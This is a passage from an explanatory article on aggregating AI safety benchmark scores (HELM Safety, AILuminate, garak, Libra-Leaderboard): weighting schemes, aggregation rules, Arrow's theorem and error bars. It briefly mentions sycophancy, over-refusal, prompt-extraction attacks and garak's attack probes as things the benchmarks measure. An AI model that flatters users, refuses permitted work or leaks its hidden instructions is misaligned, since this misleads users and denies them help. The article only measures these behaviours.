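When the true scores don't vary between benchmarks, the weights are 1:10, in proportion to the benchmarks' sizes. When they vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, the weights are nearly equal, at about 0.93:1. Extra prompts measure one benchmark's true score more precisely, but they don't show how the model would do on other kinds of test.

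With s = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, the weight is proportional to n/(n + 9), so extra prompts add little weight once a benchmark is large. A benchmark with 9 prompts gets half of the maximum possible weight, one with 100 prompts gets 92%, and one with 1,000 gets 99%.

Safety scores often vary more than this. A simple estimate of τ² is the variance of a model's benchmark scores minus the average sampling variance. For Grok-4's five HELM Safety scores, treated as pass rates, this gives a τ of about 0.24. The random-effects weights then all lie between 19.8% and 20.1%, so there is almost no statistical reason to weight by size for a model with results this uneven.

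GPT-5's scores are much closer together, with a τ of about 0.01, and they reveal a flaw in the method. SimpleSafetyTests, the smallest benchmark, gets the largest weight, about 24%, because GPT-5 scored 1.00 on it and the formula therefore estimates its sampling variance as zero, even though it has only 100 prompts. If τ were also zero, the formula would divide by zero. *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data* describes the same problem in medicine, where researchers have to drop such a study or adjust its counts by hand.

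A more serious problem is that the weights depend on the scores. *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* describes independence between weights and estimates as a central assumption of these methods. Pass rates violate it. Suppose a model scores 0.99 on one 100-prompt benchmark and 0.50 on another. The fixed-effect weights favour the higher score by about 25:1, because a rate near 1 has a small sampling variance. The weighted average is 0.97, while the simple average is 0.745. This formula is a poor fit for safety because it discounts a model's failures when they are harder to measure precisely.

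It also gives each model its own weights. A model can then do better on every benchmark and still get the lower total, as in the earlier example of two models on different mixes of prompts. Epidemiologists use common weights to compare death rates, and *Reflection on modern methods* says that standardised rates can be compared across populations when they use the same reference population. An evaluator who prefers random-effects weights should therefore compute one set for all the models, for instance by putting each benchmark's average score across them into the formula.

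Five benchmarks are too few to estimate τ well. Random-effects weighting also treats the benchmarks as a random sample from a wider population of safety tests, but someone selected them, often because they were popular or free. Random-effects weights are most useful as an argument that even someone who cares only about statistical precision should move towards equal weights once benchmarks differ.

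### Equal weights and how to divide the prompts

Equal weights are also easy to explain, and they prevent anyone from increasing a benchmark's influence by generating more questions from the same template. They suit someone who thinks each benchmark covers a separate and roughly equally important risk.

The weakness of equal weights is that they depend on what counts as one benchmark. Suppose HELM Safety listed HarmBench's three types of item (direct, contextual and copyright requests) as separate benchmarks. The suite would then have seven benchmarks instead of five, and HarmBench's share of the total would rise from 1/5 to 3/7, or 43%. If Grok-4 scored 0.40 on each type, its total would fall from 0.838 to 0.713. GPT-5's total would hardly change, because GPT-5 did about equally well on all the benchmarks.

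XSTest raises the same issue. There are good reasons to separate its harmless prompts from its unsafe ones, but listing them as two benchmarks would increase XSTest's share from 20% to 33%. Dividing each benchmark's original weight among its parts avoids this. Each part of XSTest would get 10%, and each type of HarmBench item would get 6.7%.

Near-duplicate benchmarks cause the opposite problem, because they add to the count without measuring anything new. If HELM Safety added a second benchmark of requests much like HarmBench's, that kind of request would make up a third of the overall score. If Grok-4 scored 0.40 on the new benchmark, as it did on HarmBench, its overall score would drop to 0.765, although nobody would have learned anything new about the model. A developer could exploit this by promoting several similar benchmarks that its models pass.

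Splitting a benchmark doesn't change its total weight when benchmarks are weighted by prompt count, because the parts together have as many prompts as the whole. But prompt weights are just as vulnerable to duplication, and a script can produce duplicate prompts far faster than researchers can publish duplicate benchmarks. Ailem and colleagues looked for redundant prompts within four capability benchmarks. They grouped prompts that the same models tended to pass or fail, then recomputed the scores in several ways, such as keeping one representative prompt from each group. Some models moved by as many as five places in the rankings. Evaluators could group whole benchmarks in the same way and give each group the weight of a single benchmark.

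### Categories, caps and logarithms

A more common way to share weight is to average scores within each category of harm, then average across the categories. This matches a lottery that picks a category at random, then a benchmark in it, then a prompt. One reasonable division of HELM Safety has three categories: bias (BBQ), harmful requests (HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam), and over-refusal (XSTest, although it also has unsafe prompts).

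This limits the damage from splitting and duplication. If an evaluator listed HarmBench's three item types separately, HarmBench's share would still rise from 11% to 20%, but harmful requests as a whole would stay at a third. However, someone now has to choose the categories, and a benchmark alone in its category gets a lot of weight. It helps to take the categories from outside the suite. Yu and colleagues note that AIR-Bench based its categories on 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, so nobody drew them up to suit a particular model, though they may still be wrong.

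Another compromise is to weight each benchmark by its number of prompts up to a cap, so that w_k is proportional to the smaller of n_k and some maximum. HELM Safety's limit of 1,000 prompts would have this effect if the suite pooled its results. An evaluator can also run every prompt and cap only the weights, which keeps the extra precision without letting the largest benchmark dominate the average. However, the earlier comparison of caps showed that the level of the cap can determine which model ranks first, so the choice of level needs a reason other than the cost of running prompts.

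Weighting benchmarks by the logarithm of their size shrinks the differences in size more smoothly. MosaicML's Eval Gauntlet, a tool for combining scores on capability tests, let users weight the tests in each category equally, by size, or by the base-2 logarithm of size. BBQ is 585 times as large as SimpleSafetyTests, but with logarithmic weighting it would get only 2.4 times as much weight.

The table below shows how these schemes would distribute the weight in HELM Safety and how they would affect two of the 2026 models. The log-size and full-size rows use the benchmarks' sizes at launch, and the capped row uses the numbers of prompts HELM Safety runs.

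| Weights | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | Grok 4.3 | GLM 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0.874 | 0.812 |
| By category | 33.3% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 0.839 | 0.776 |
| Log size | 28.9% | 27.8% | 16.1% | 15.2% | 12.1% | 0.840 | 0.857 |
| Capped at 1,000 | 33.9% | 33.8% | 15.3% | 13.6% | 3.4% | 0.818 | 0.880 |
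| Full size | 59.5% | 39.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.736 | 0.993 |

Grok 4.3 leads with equal and category weights, and GLM 5.1 leads with the rest. Even log-size weights, which look moderate, change the order. They are also the hardest to justify, because it is difficult to name a question they answer. Nobody believes that a harm becomes one unit more important each time its benchmark doubles in size. Category weights at least reflect a claim people can debate, that bias, harmful requests and over-refusal matter equally.

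All these figures are nominal weights. The effective weights also depend on how much the models' scores vary.

### Severity weights

Some failures are much worse than others, and none of the schemes so far reflects that. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report*, do so for computer security. Their benchmark asks models to write or repair code in 98 cases based on real vulnerabilities at Alibaba. Security engineers rated each case by what an attacker could do:

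| Severity | Typical consequence | Cases | Weight per case | Share of cases | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Attacker can run code remotely or take over the system | 34 | 4 | 34.7% | 54.6% |
| High | Exposed data, or access to files or internal networks | 49 | 2 | 50.0% | 39.4% |
| Medium | Attack needs a user's action or special conditions | 15 | 1 | 15.3% | 6.0% |

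Suppose one model fails all 34 critical cases, another fails 34 of the high-severity cases, and neither fails any others. Both pass 65.3% of the cases. With the severity weights, the first scores 45.4% and the second 72.7%.

Chen and colleagues report both a weighted score and one in which every weight is 1, which is good practice. However, the difference between the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of severity, because the weighted score also gives prompts without a security hint four times the weight of prompts with one.

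Severity weights don't always change an average much. Like weights based on benchmark size, they matter only if they are related to the scores. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested systems that answer questions about building rules, and gave life-safety items a weight of 3, compliance items 2 and general items 1. The weights changed the error rate by about 4%, and the largest change they could have made was about 17%. The systems made errors at similar rates on all three kinds of item, and at least 86 of the 150 items had the top weight.

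Severity is also only half of what determines harm. Yu and colleagues argue that safety benchmarks should follow engineering practice and treat risk as severity multiplied by likelihood. For a suite, this gives

expected harm per request = Σ u_k (1 − s_k) h_k

Let u_k be the share of real requests in category k, and h_k the average harm from one unsafe response in that category. If the weight w_k is proportional to u_k h_k, then expected harm is proportional to 1 minus the total. A model with a total of 0.90 would then cause twice as much expected harm as one with 0.95, which isn't true of any of the other averages. This assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of failures. Yu and colleagues doubt that it does for extremism, where harm can spread through a society.

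Their worked example, on copyright, shows how uncertain h_k can be. They estimated that infringing responses might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users about $10,000 a year. To get this figure, they multiplied a model's failure rate, the share of queries that try to get around its safeguards, the share of complaints that reach court, the number of queries per year, and a typical damages award of about $32,000. They chose a typical award deliberately, but an expected cost requires the mean award, which large cases dominate. US awards between 2011 and 2020 mostly fell between $345 and $2.9 million. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with that spread, the mean is about 13 times the typical award, so the expected cost would be well over $100,000 a year.

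Copyright is an easy case because courts award damages for it. Those awards vary by a factor of more than 8,000 within a single kind of harm, so weights of 4, 2 and 1 look very compressed by comparison. Self-harm and bias have no similar monetary measure, and people disagree about their severity. In research that Yu and colleagues cite, men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did. Of the 210 benchmarks in their review, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those include a principled reason for the levels.

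Severity weights and equal weights both rest on contestable judgements about which harms are worst. Readers can fairly object to unexplained severity weights, but that isn't a reason to prefer equal weights. In WildChat, requests for sexual content are about 119 times as common as requests about self-harm. Giving the two categories equal weight therefore matches expected harm only if an unsafe response about self-harm is about 119 times as damaging. That ratio may be roughly right, but few people who take a simple average have considered it.

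Evidence can settle part of the disagreement. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), which scores judge models on three kinds of failure, states that its default weights reflect its authors' view of how serious each kind is. It proposes learning better weights from later outcomes, such as expert-confirmed errors, and expects different applications to need different weights. Because it reports a separate score for each kind of failure, anyone can apply new weights without repeating the tests.

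For most suites, nobody has such outcome data yet. A sensible default is to average within categories chosen in advance, weight the categories equally unless there is a stated reason not to, and use the same weights for every model. If an evaluator has a view about severity, a few coarse levels with written criteria are easier to defend than precise-looking numbers. Publishing the unweighted total alongside the weighted one lets readers see how much the severity weights change the result. Readers may also want to know whether other plausible weights would give the same ranking, which requires a separate calculation.

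## Rules that keep a weak result visible

In an arithmetic mean, simple or weighted, high scores on some benchmarks can offset a low score on another, a property called compensation. For example, Grok-4's simple average of 0.84 on HELM Safety combines 0.40 on HarmBench with at least 0.92 on each of the other four benchmarks. A model that scored 0.84 on all five would have the same average but would handle harmful requests far better.

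Strong results compensate more for a weak one as a suite grows. Completely failing one of five equally weighted benchmarks lowers a model's average by 0.20, while completely failing one of the 57 tasks on Libra-Leaderboard lowers it by less than 0.02.

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) asks whether high performance on one task can make up for low performance on another. For safety, it can when the total tracks expected harm, which weighting by usage and severity is meant to achieve. Other rules make more sense when one bad result should rule a model out. For example, a hospital might reject a chatbot that mishandles conversations about self-harm, however well it avoids stereotypes.

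### Four rules on the same five scores

| Rule | Formula | Grok-4's total | Value of 0.01 on HarmBench compared with 0.01 on BBQ | Total for one score of 0 and four of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Σ s_k / K | 0.84 | Equal | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean | (s_1 × s_2 × … × s_K)^(1/K) | 0.80 | 2.4 times as much | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | K / Σ (1/s_k) | 0.74 | 5.5 times as much | 0 |
| Minimum | Lowest s_k | 0.40 | Only HarmBench counts | 0 |

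The geometric mean gives equal weight to equal percentage changes, so raising one score from 0.40 to 0.44 increases the mean as much as raising another from 0.90 to 0.99. The harmonic mean penalises low scores more heavily. Neither rule is obviously related to how much harm a model causes. Both favour even results, but still let high scores partly offset low ones.

The geometric and harmonic means both fall to zero if any score is zero, which is a problem when the zero comes from a technical fault. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's suspect BBQ score of 0.00 would make both means 0 whatever it scored elsewhere.

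These two rules also hide weak results if an evaluator applies them to failure rates. Grok-4's failure rates are 0.60, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03, and their geometric mean is 0.08. Subtracting that from 1 gives 0.92, which makes Grok-4 look safer than the arithmetic mean does. GPT-5 would get a perfect total, because its failure rate on SimpleSafetyTests rounds to zero.

The minimum doesn't let high scores compensate for a low one, but it ignores most of the data. Grok-4 would have the same minimum if its other four scores were all 0.45. Using the minimum also means treating a given score as equally bad on every benchmark. Five of the six 2025 models score lowest on HarmBench, so ranking the models by their minimums reproduces the HarmBench ranking.

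Chance also lowers the minimum score, especially when benchmarks are small. Suppose a model's true score is 0.90 on each of five benchmarks with 100 prompts each. Its lowest observed score will average about 0.865, because at least one benchmark usually comes out low. With 20 such benchmarks, the lowest score would average about 0.84, so a developer could get a worse result just by running more tests.

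### Grades within tiers

Some evaluators combine several of these rules. The open-source tool garak attacks a language model with many sets of prompts, called probes, and uses programs called detectors to check whether the attacks worked. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes how the tool turns the results into one number between 1 and 5, where higher is better:

1. Each pair of probe and detector gets two grades from 1 to 5. One is for the pass rate, and the other is for the Z-score, which shows how far the pass rate is above or below the average for other models.
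2. The lower of the two grades becomes the grade for that pair.
3. The tool sorts the pairs into tiers by importance and leaves out everything below Tier 2.
4. It takes the harmonic mean of the grades in each tier.
5. It averages the two tiers, giving Tier 1 twice the weight of Tier 2, and rounds to one decimal.

Suppose Tier 1 has four pairs. Three have a grade of 5. The fourth has a 4 for its pass rate but a 1 for its Z-score because other models do much better, so its grade is 1. The harmonic mean for the tier is 2.5, while an arithmetic mean would be 4. If every grade in Tier 2 is 4, the final score is (2 × 2.5 + 4) / 3 = 3.0.

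One bad grade lowers the harmonic mean less when there are more grades. With 19 grades of 5 and one of 1, the harmonic mean is 4.2, which looks reassuring. The last step also lets good grades in one tier offset bad grades in another, so a model with the worst grade throughout Tier 1 and the best throughout Tier 2 would get 2.3 rather than 1.

Scores from different versions of garak aren't comparable. According to garak's *Calibration* page, the relative grades come from comparing a model with a "bag" of state-of-the-art models, which the developers choose partly for recency. An unchanged model's score is therefore likely to fall in later versions. The tool prints a checksum with each score, and scores with different checksums aren't comparable. garak's developers also tell users never to rely on the single score instead of the full report.

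### Grades relative to a reference system

The industry consortium MLCommons uses letter-style grades for its AILuminate benchmark. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm, and 1,000 confidential prompts for each. Several judge models together classify each response as breaking the benchmark's rules or not. The system's score is the percentage of responses that break them, so lower is better.

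The overall score pools all 12,000 responses. Because every hazard has the same number of prompts, this is also the simple average of the 12 hazard scores. The next step is to divide it by the score of a reference system:

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses are unsafe |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
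| Fair | At least 1.5 times but less than 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

The reference system combines the two best-scoring models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. Its score, overall and for each hazard, is the worse of the two models' scores, so at least two such models always earn a Good or better. As small open models improve, the standard rises, and a system's grade can drop even if its behaviour doesn't change.

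In the overall grade, good results in some hazard categories can fully offset a poor result in another. Suppose the reference system gives unsafe responses to 2% of prompts, both overall and in each category. Another system gives unsafe responses to 10% of the prompts about child sexual exploitation and to none of the others. That is 100 unsafe responses to 12,000 prompts, or 0.8%, so its overall grade is Very Good. Its grade for child sexual exploitation is Poor, because 10% is five times the reference rate. The weak result is visible only because MLCommons publishes a grade for each category next to the overall one.

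Even the hazard grades can count a failure under the wrong hazard, because they are based on the topic of the prompt. If a prompt about defamation leads a model to help with fraud, the failure counts under defamation.

Errors by the judge models are a bigger concern. Ghosh and colleagues call them the largest source of error they observed, and say the possible range for one system can span several grades. They designed the judges to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so the judges wrongly flag many safe ones. Dividing by the reference score only partly corrects for this, even though the judges also wrongly flag the reference system's safe responses. If the true rates were 4% for a system and 1% for the reference, the ratio would be 4 and the grade Poor. If the judges also flagged 2% of all safe responses, the measured rates would be about 5.9% and 3.0%, so the ratio would be about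 2 and the grade Fair.

### Distance from a perfect score

Libra-Leaderboard ranks models on safety and capability together. Li and colleagues wanted to reward models that do well on both, so they measure how far a model is from a perfect score on each. With x for the safety score and y for the capability score,

total = 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

Squaring the shortfalls makes one large shortfall worse than two medium ones. Li and colleagues compare this formula with the simple average and with the root mean square, √((x² + y²)/2). Three imaginary models show the difference:

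| Safety | Capability | Simple average | Root mean square | Libra formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

If two models have the same simple average, the one with the larger gap between its safety and ability scores gets a higher root mean square but a lower Libra score. The Libra formula weights safety and ability equally, though, so a perfectly safe model with modest abilities gets the same total as a very capable model that often behaves unsafely. Someone who cares mainly about safety would need different weights or a minimum safety score.

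The formula also can't show a weak score on one of the tests in the safety average. Claude 3.5 Haiku has the highest safety average but scored only 0.25 on a test of whether attackers can extract a model's hidden instructions. GPT-4o scored 0.85 on that test.

An evaluator could apply the same formula to the benchmarks themselves. For Grok-4's five HELM Safety scores, it gives 0.73, slightly below the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean falls to zero when any score is zero, but this formula would give 0.55 to a model with one score of 0 and four of 1.

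### Totals built from ranks

Another approach is to rank the models on each benchmark and combine the ranks. This avoids the need for a common scale, because doubling every score on a benchmark leaves its ranking unchanged. Three versions are common:

- In a Borda count, a model gets one point for each model it beats on each benchmark, and half a point for each tie. The model with the most points ranks first.
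- The mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats on a benchmark, averaged over the benchmarks. It always gives the same ranking as the Borda count.
- The Kemeny consensus is the ranking that disagrees least with the benchmarks' own rankings. A disagreement is a pair of models that the two rankings put in opposite orders.

Finding the Kemeny consensus can take far too long, because 20 models have more than 2 quintillion possible orders. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, therefore use the Borda count as an approximation. They tested it on simulated scores for 20 systems and 20 tasks, and reversed the true order of the systems on some of the tasks. With the arithmetic mean, reversing between two and five tasks was enough to put more than three quarters of the pairs in the wrong order. With their best rank-based method, it took 10 or 11.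 However, the simulated scores had no upper or lower limit, so a few tasks could distort the mean more than they could with safety scores between 0 and 1.

A weak result is hard to see in a rank-based total. Grok-4's 0.40 on HarmBench puts it last of the six 2025 models and earns it no Borda points, but it would also earn none with a score of 0.46 or 0. A lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.50. Points from one benchmark can also make up for missing points on another.

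A model's rank can also depend on which other models are compared. Among the seven 2026 models on HELM Safety, GLM 5.1 has 13.5 Borda points and Grok 4.3 has 12.5. Without Qwen3.6 Max Preview, Grok would still have 12.5, because it doesn't beat Qwen on any benchmark. GLM would have only 12, because it beats Qwen on BBQ and ties with it on AnthropicRedTeam. Adding Qwen therefore moves GLM ahead of Grok, although neither model's benchmark scores change.

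Rofin and colleagues measured how often adding a system changes the order of those already ranked, using results for 30 systems on GLUE, a suite of language tests. They started with two random systems and added the others one at a time. The order changed an average of about eight times per run under the Borda count and about three times under the Copeland rule, which scores each system by the number of systems it beats minus the number that beat it. It never changed under the arithmetic mean, because a system's average doesn't depend on the other systems.

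### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings can avoid every such problem. In this setting, the benchmarks are the voters and the models are the candidates. With at least two benchmarks and three models, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of benchmark rankings.
- It always produces a complete and consistent ranking, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
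- If every benchmark puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single benchmark always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the benchmarks rank those two models.

The Borda count fails the last condition, as the example with Qwen shows. Deciding each pair of models by majority vote meets that condition, but the results can form a cycle. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found a cycle when they compared three models on a logic test by accuracy, speed and length of output. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so no ranking agrees with all three results.

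Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. An arithmetic mean uses the scores themselves, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. But the mean requires scores on a common scale, a requirement that rank-based rules are meant to avoid.

The first condition is also stricter than benchmarks require, because real rankings tend to follow patterns. Gordienko and colleagues describe three patterns under which majority votes give a consistent ranking and meet Arrow's other conditions:

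- The models fit on a line, for instance from small to large, so that each measure has one best point and models do worse the further they are from it. (This needs an odd number of measures.)
- Any set of three or more models contains a group that every measure ranks entirely above or entirely below the rest. (This also needs an odd number.)
- Any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

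They looked for these patterns in HELM's results on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a knowledge test, using many small sets of models and measures. Majority votes gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The figure was 100% with three measures of accuracy, but 81% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Consistent rankings are therefore easiest to get when the measures are nearly the same, which is also when combining them matters least. In OpenML, another collection, only four of 80 datasets had one of the three patterns, though 40 gave a consistent ranking anyway. Another 21 gave no consistent ranking, but one model still beat all the others.

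When there is no consistent ranking and no overall winner, Gordienko and colleagues suggest publishing a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. HELM Safety doesn't need a shortlist, because majority votes give a consistent ranking for both the six 2025 models and the seven from 2026, in the same order as the simple average. Grok 4.3 stays above GLM 5.1 whether or not Qwen is included, because it scores higher on three of the five benchmarks.

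### When the rule makes little difference

Changing the rule often barely changes the ranking. The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means put the six 2025 models in the same order. Ranking by lowest score swaps only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, whose lowest scores are 0.65 and 0.66.

*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) found similar stability when it compared ten ways of prompting models to make moral judgements. Each method had one score for moral competence and one for safety, which covered resistance to attacks and over-refusal. The paper combined the two scores with a harmonic, an arithmetic and a geometric mean, and with a version of the harmonic mean that gave less weight to a nearly saturated test. The top three methods were the same under all four means, and no method moved more than one place from its rank under the ordinary harmonic mean.

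This is largely because the top two methods, which both included worked examples in the prompt, beat the other eight on competence and on safety, so any rule that rewards higher scores on both would keep them ahead. The totals still changed a lot for methods with uneven scores. One method that led the model through a series of moral questions scored 0.14 for competence and 0.65 for safety, and its total was 0.39 with the arithmetic mean but 0.22 with the harmonic mean.

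The weights mattered more when Thomas and colleagues ranked the four models than when they ranked the prompting methods. Claude Sonnet 4 came second when competence had more weight and last when safety did, with the same type of mean in both cases.

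## Measuring how far a total can be trusted

Grok-4's simple average on HELM Safety is 0.838, but other prompts, weights or benchmarks could have given a different figure. The choice of benchmarks affects Grok-4's average about 14 times as much as the choice of prompts, yet error bars usually cover only the uncertainty from prompts.

### Three uncertainties in one score

| What could have been different | Simple average (83.8%) | Prompt-weighted average (87.7%) |
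|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Standard error of 0.8 points | Standard error of 0.5 points |
| Weights | 3.9 points from the other average | 3.9 points from the other average |
| Benchmarks | Standard error of 11.0 points | Standard error of 8.4 points |

A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. An interval of about two standard errors on each side of the estimate should contain the true value 95% of the time, if the assumptions hold.

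**Prompts.** If the benchmarks and weights are fixed, the standard error of a total is

SE = √(Σ w_k² s_k(1 − s_k) / n_k)

The figures below assume that each benchmark's prompts are an independent random sample from a large population of similar prompts, and that every response scores 0 or 1. For Grok-4's simple average, SimpleSafetyTests contributes 49% of the variance and HarmBench 40%. Expanding SimpleSafetyTests from 100 prompts to 400 would cut the standard error from 0.77 points to 0.61, while adding 1,000 BBQ questions would barely change it.

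HELM Safety's judges also give partial credit, as Stanford AIMS notes for AnthropicRedTeam. According to Miller (2024) in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, partial credit tends to make the formula's error bars too wide. An evaluator who has the individual response scores can replace s_k(1 − s_k) with the variance of those scores.

The formula also fails for perfect scores, such as GPT-5's 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests. The Wilson interval, an alternative for pass rates, runs from 96.3% to 100% for that score. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites a warning that standard error bars can mislead when a benchmark has only a few hundred prompts. Three of HELM Safety's five benchmarks are that small.

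**Weights.** The 3.9-point gap shows how much the total depends on which of two particular sets of weights is used, assuming both are reasonable. It isn't a standard error, because nobody drew the weights at random. Running more prompts of the same kinds wouldn't make it easier to choose between the two sets.

Suppose the five benchmarks are a random sample of the safety benchmarks an evaluator might have used. The standard error of the simple average is then the standard deviation of the five scores divided by √5, or 0.246/√5 = 0.110. This figure already includes the error from sampling prompts, which accounts for only about 0.5% of the variance.

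The 11-point standard error is itself very rough. With only five benchmarks, the usual 95% interval would run from 53% to 114%, and no score can exceed 100%. Almost all the spread comes from HarmBench, and without it the standard error would be 1.1 points. The assumption of random selection is also doubtful, as it was for random-effects weights. Still, the calculation is a useful warning about Grok-4. The same calculation gives 0.6 points for GPT-5, whose scores are all close together.

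The relevant uncertainty depends on the claim. For the claim that Grok-4 averages 84% on these five benchmarks with equal weights, it comes from sampling the prompts. The claim that Grok-4 behaves safely 84% of the time in general is also uncertain because of the choice of benchmarks.

### A narrow error bar can be misleading

If HELM Safety ran all 98,324 prompts in the full benchmarks and pooled them, and Grok-4's score on each benchmark stayed the same, Grok-4's total would be 94.6%. The standard error would be 0.07 points, giving a 95% interval from about 94.5% to 94.8%.

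The interval makes the weighted average look far more precise than the simple average of 83.8%, but it doesn't show whether BBQ should have 59.5% of the weight. More prompts would narrow the interval further without reducing the difference between the two averages.

### Prompts from the same template

Even the uncertainty from prompt sampling is often larger than the simple formula gives, because prompts aren't always independent. BBQ's 325 templates expand into about 175 questions each (Parrish et al.). If a template's wording causes a model to answer one question wrong, it will probably cause errors on many of that template's other questions.

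Suppose a benchmark has ten questions from each of ten templates, and a model passes every question from nine templates but fails every question from the tenth. Its score is 90%. Because the answers within each template are all the same, the 100 answers amount to only ten independent results, and the correct standard error is about 9.5 percentage points. The ordinary formula gives 3 points because it treats all 100 answers as independent.

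Clustered standard errors correct this. Each template is a cluster, and the formula is

SE = (1/n) √(Σ_c (Σ_i (x_ci − s))²)

Here x_ci is the score on question i in cluster c, s is the benchmark score, and n is the number of questions. The formula adds up each cluster's deviations from s before squaring them. If a model tends to pass or fail a cluster's questions together, the deviations accumulate and the standard error grows. Deviations mostly cancel when the results are unrelated, so the standard error is then close to the ordinary one.

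The difference can be large. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three capability benchmarks. The clustered error was three times as large as the other on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in several languages, but only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

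How much information BBQ's questions provide depends on the correlation between scores within a template. If each template has m questions with a correlation of ρ, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of questions by that factor gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

| Correlation within a template | 999 questions, as in HELM Safety | All 58,492 questions |
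|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 58,492 |
| 0.05 | 905 | 5,879 |
| 0.1 | 827 | 3,095 |
| 0.3 | 616 | 1,069 |
| 1 | 325 | 325 |

The table assumes that the questions are spread evenly over the templates. With a correlation of 0.1, running 59 times as many questions would provide less than four times as much information. BBQ can therefore provide much less information about a model than its full size suggests, which weakens even the purely statistical argument for weighting by the number of prompts. The responses behind HELM Safety's scores are public, so an evaluator could estimate the actual correlation for each model.

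Other benchmarks can have clusters. A small group of crowdworkers wrote most of the attacks in AnthropicRedTeam, and one person's attacks may resemble each other. Several answers from a model to the same prompt also form a cluster. Miller recommends averaging those answers before calculating the standard error across prompts. Extra answers reduce only the variance that comes from randomness in the model's responses. In one of Miller's examples, two answers per prompt cut the total variance by a third, but no number of answers could cut it by more than two thirds.

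Whole benchmarks can also serve as clusters. The first table's figure of 8.4 points for the prompt-weighted average comes from this method, with a correction for having only five clusters.

### Comparing two models

Two models' error bars can overlap even when there is good evidence that one scores higher. When both models answered the same prompts, it is better to subtract their scores prompt by prompt and find the standard error of the mean difference. If the two models tend to fail the same prompts, much of the chance variation cancels. For example, if their scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

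GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.2 points on HELM Safety's simple average. Without pairing the two models' results by prompt, the standard error of that lead from prompt sampling is about 0.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.0. The lead therefore looks real for these five benchmarks, ignoring clustering and rounding. But if the benchmarks are treated as a sample from a larger set, the standard error is 1.3 points, which is larger than the lead, so a different selection of benchmarks could easily put Claude ahead.

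A leaderboard involves many such comparisons, and some differences will look significant by chance. The six models tabulated earlier form 15 pairs. If all were equally safe and each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, there would be 0.75 false alarms on average. Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false alarm by setting a stricter threshold.

In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) compared nine models' scores on MMLU, a knowledge test. Although the test has 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not statistically significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas couldn't pair the models' responses to each question. A paired test might have found more of the gaps significant. The evalci software can run paired tests, calculate clustered intervals and read results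 directly from HELM and lm-evaluation-harness.

### Would the ranking survive different benchmarks?

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks covering bias (BBQ), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and refusal (a mix of XSTest and OR-Bench). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, programs that organise a model's work into several steps. After exclusions, the study had 60,112 scored responses.

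One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a task into parts and then combines the answers. It lowered the prompt-weighted average by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1. Its effects varied widely across benchmarks: −19.4 points on TruthfulQA, −8.3 on BBQ, +0.2 on sycophancy and +6.7 on refusal. The simple average of those four effects is −5.2 points, which is outside the interval. Without TruthfulQA, it is −0.5. The interval is correct for the weighted average, but it doesn't show how much that average depends on one benchmark.

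Benchmark choice explained 15.1% of the variation in whether responses were safe, compared with 1.5% for the model and 0.5% for the scaffold. Most of the rest was variation between responses from the same model on the same benchmark and scaffold. The 15.1% mainly reflects some benchmarks being harder than others. It isn't evidence that rankings are unreliable, because a benchmark that is equally hard for every model doesn't affect their order. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes the same point about difficult tasks.

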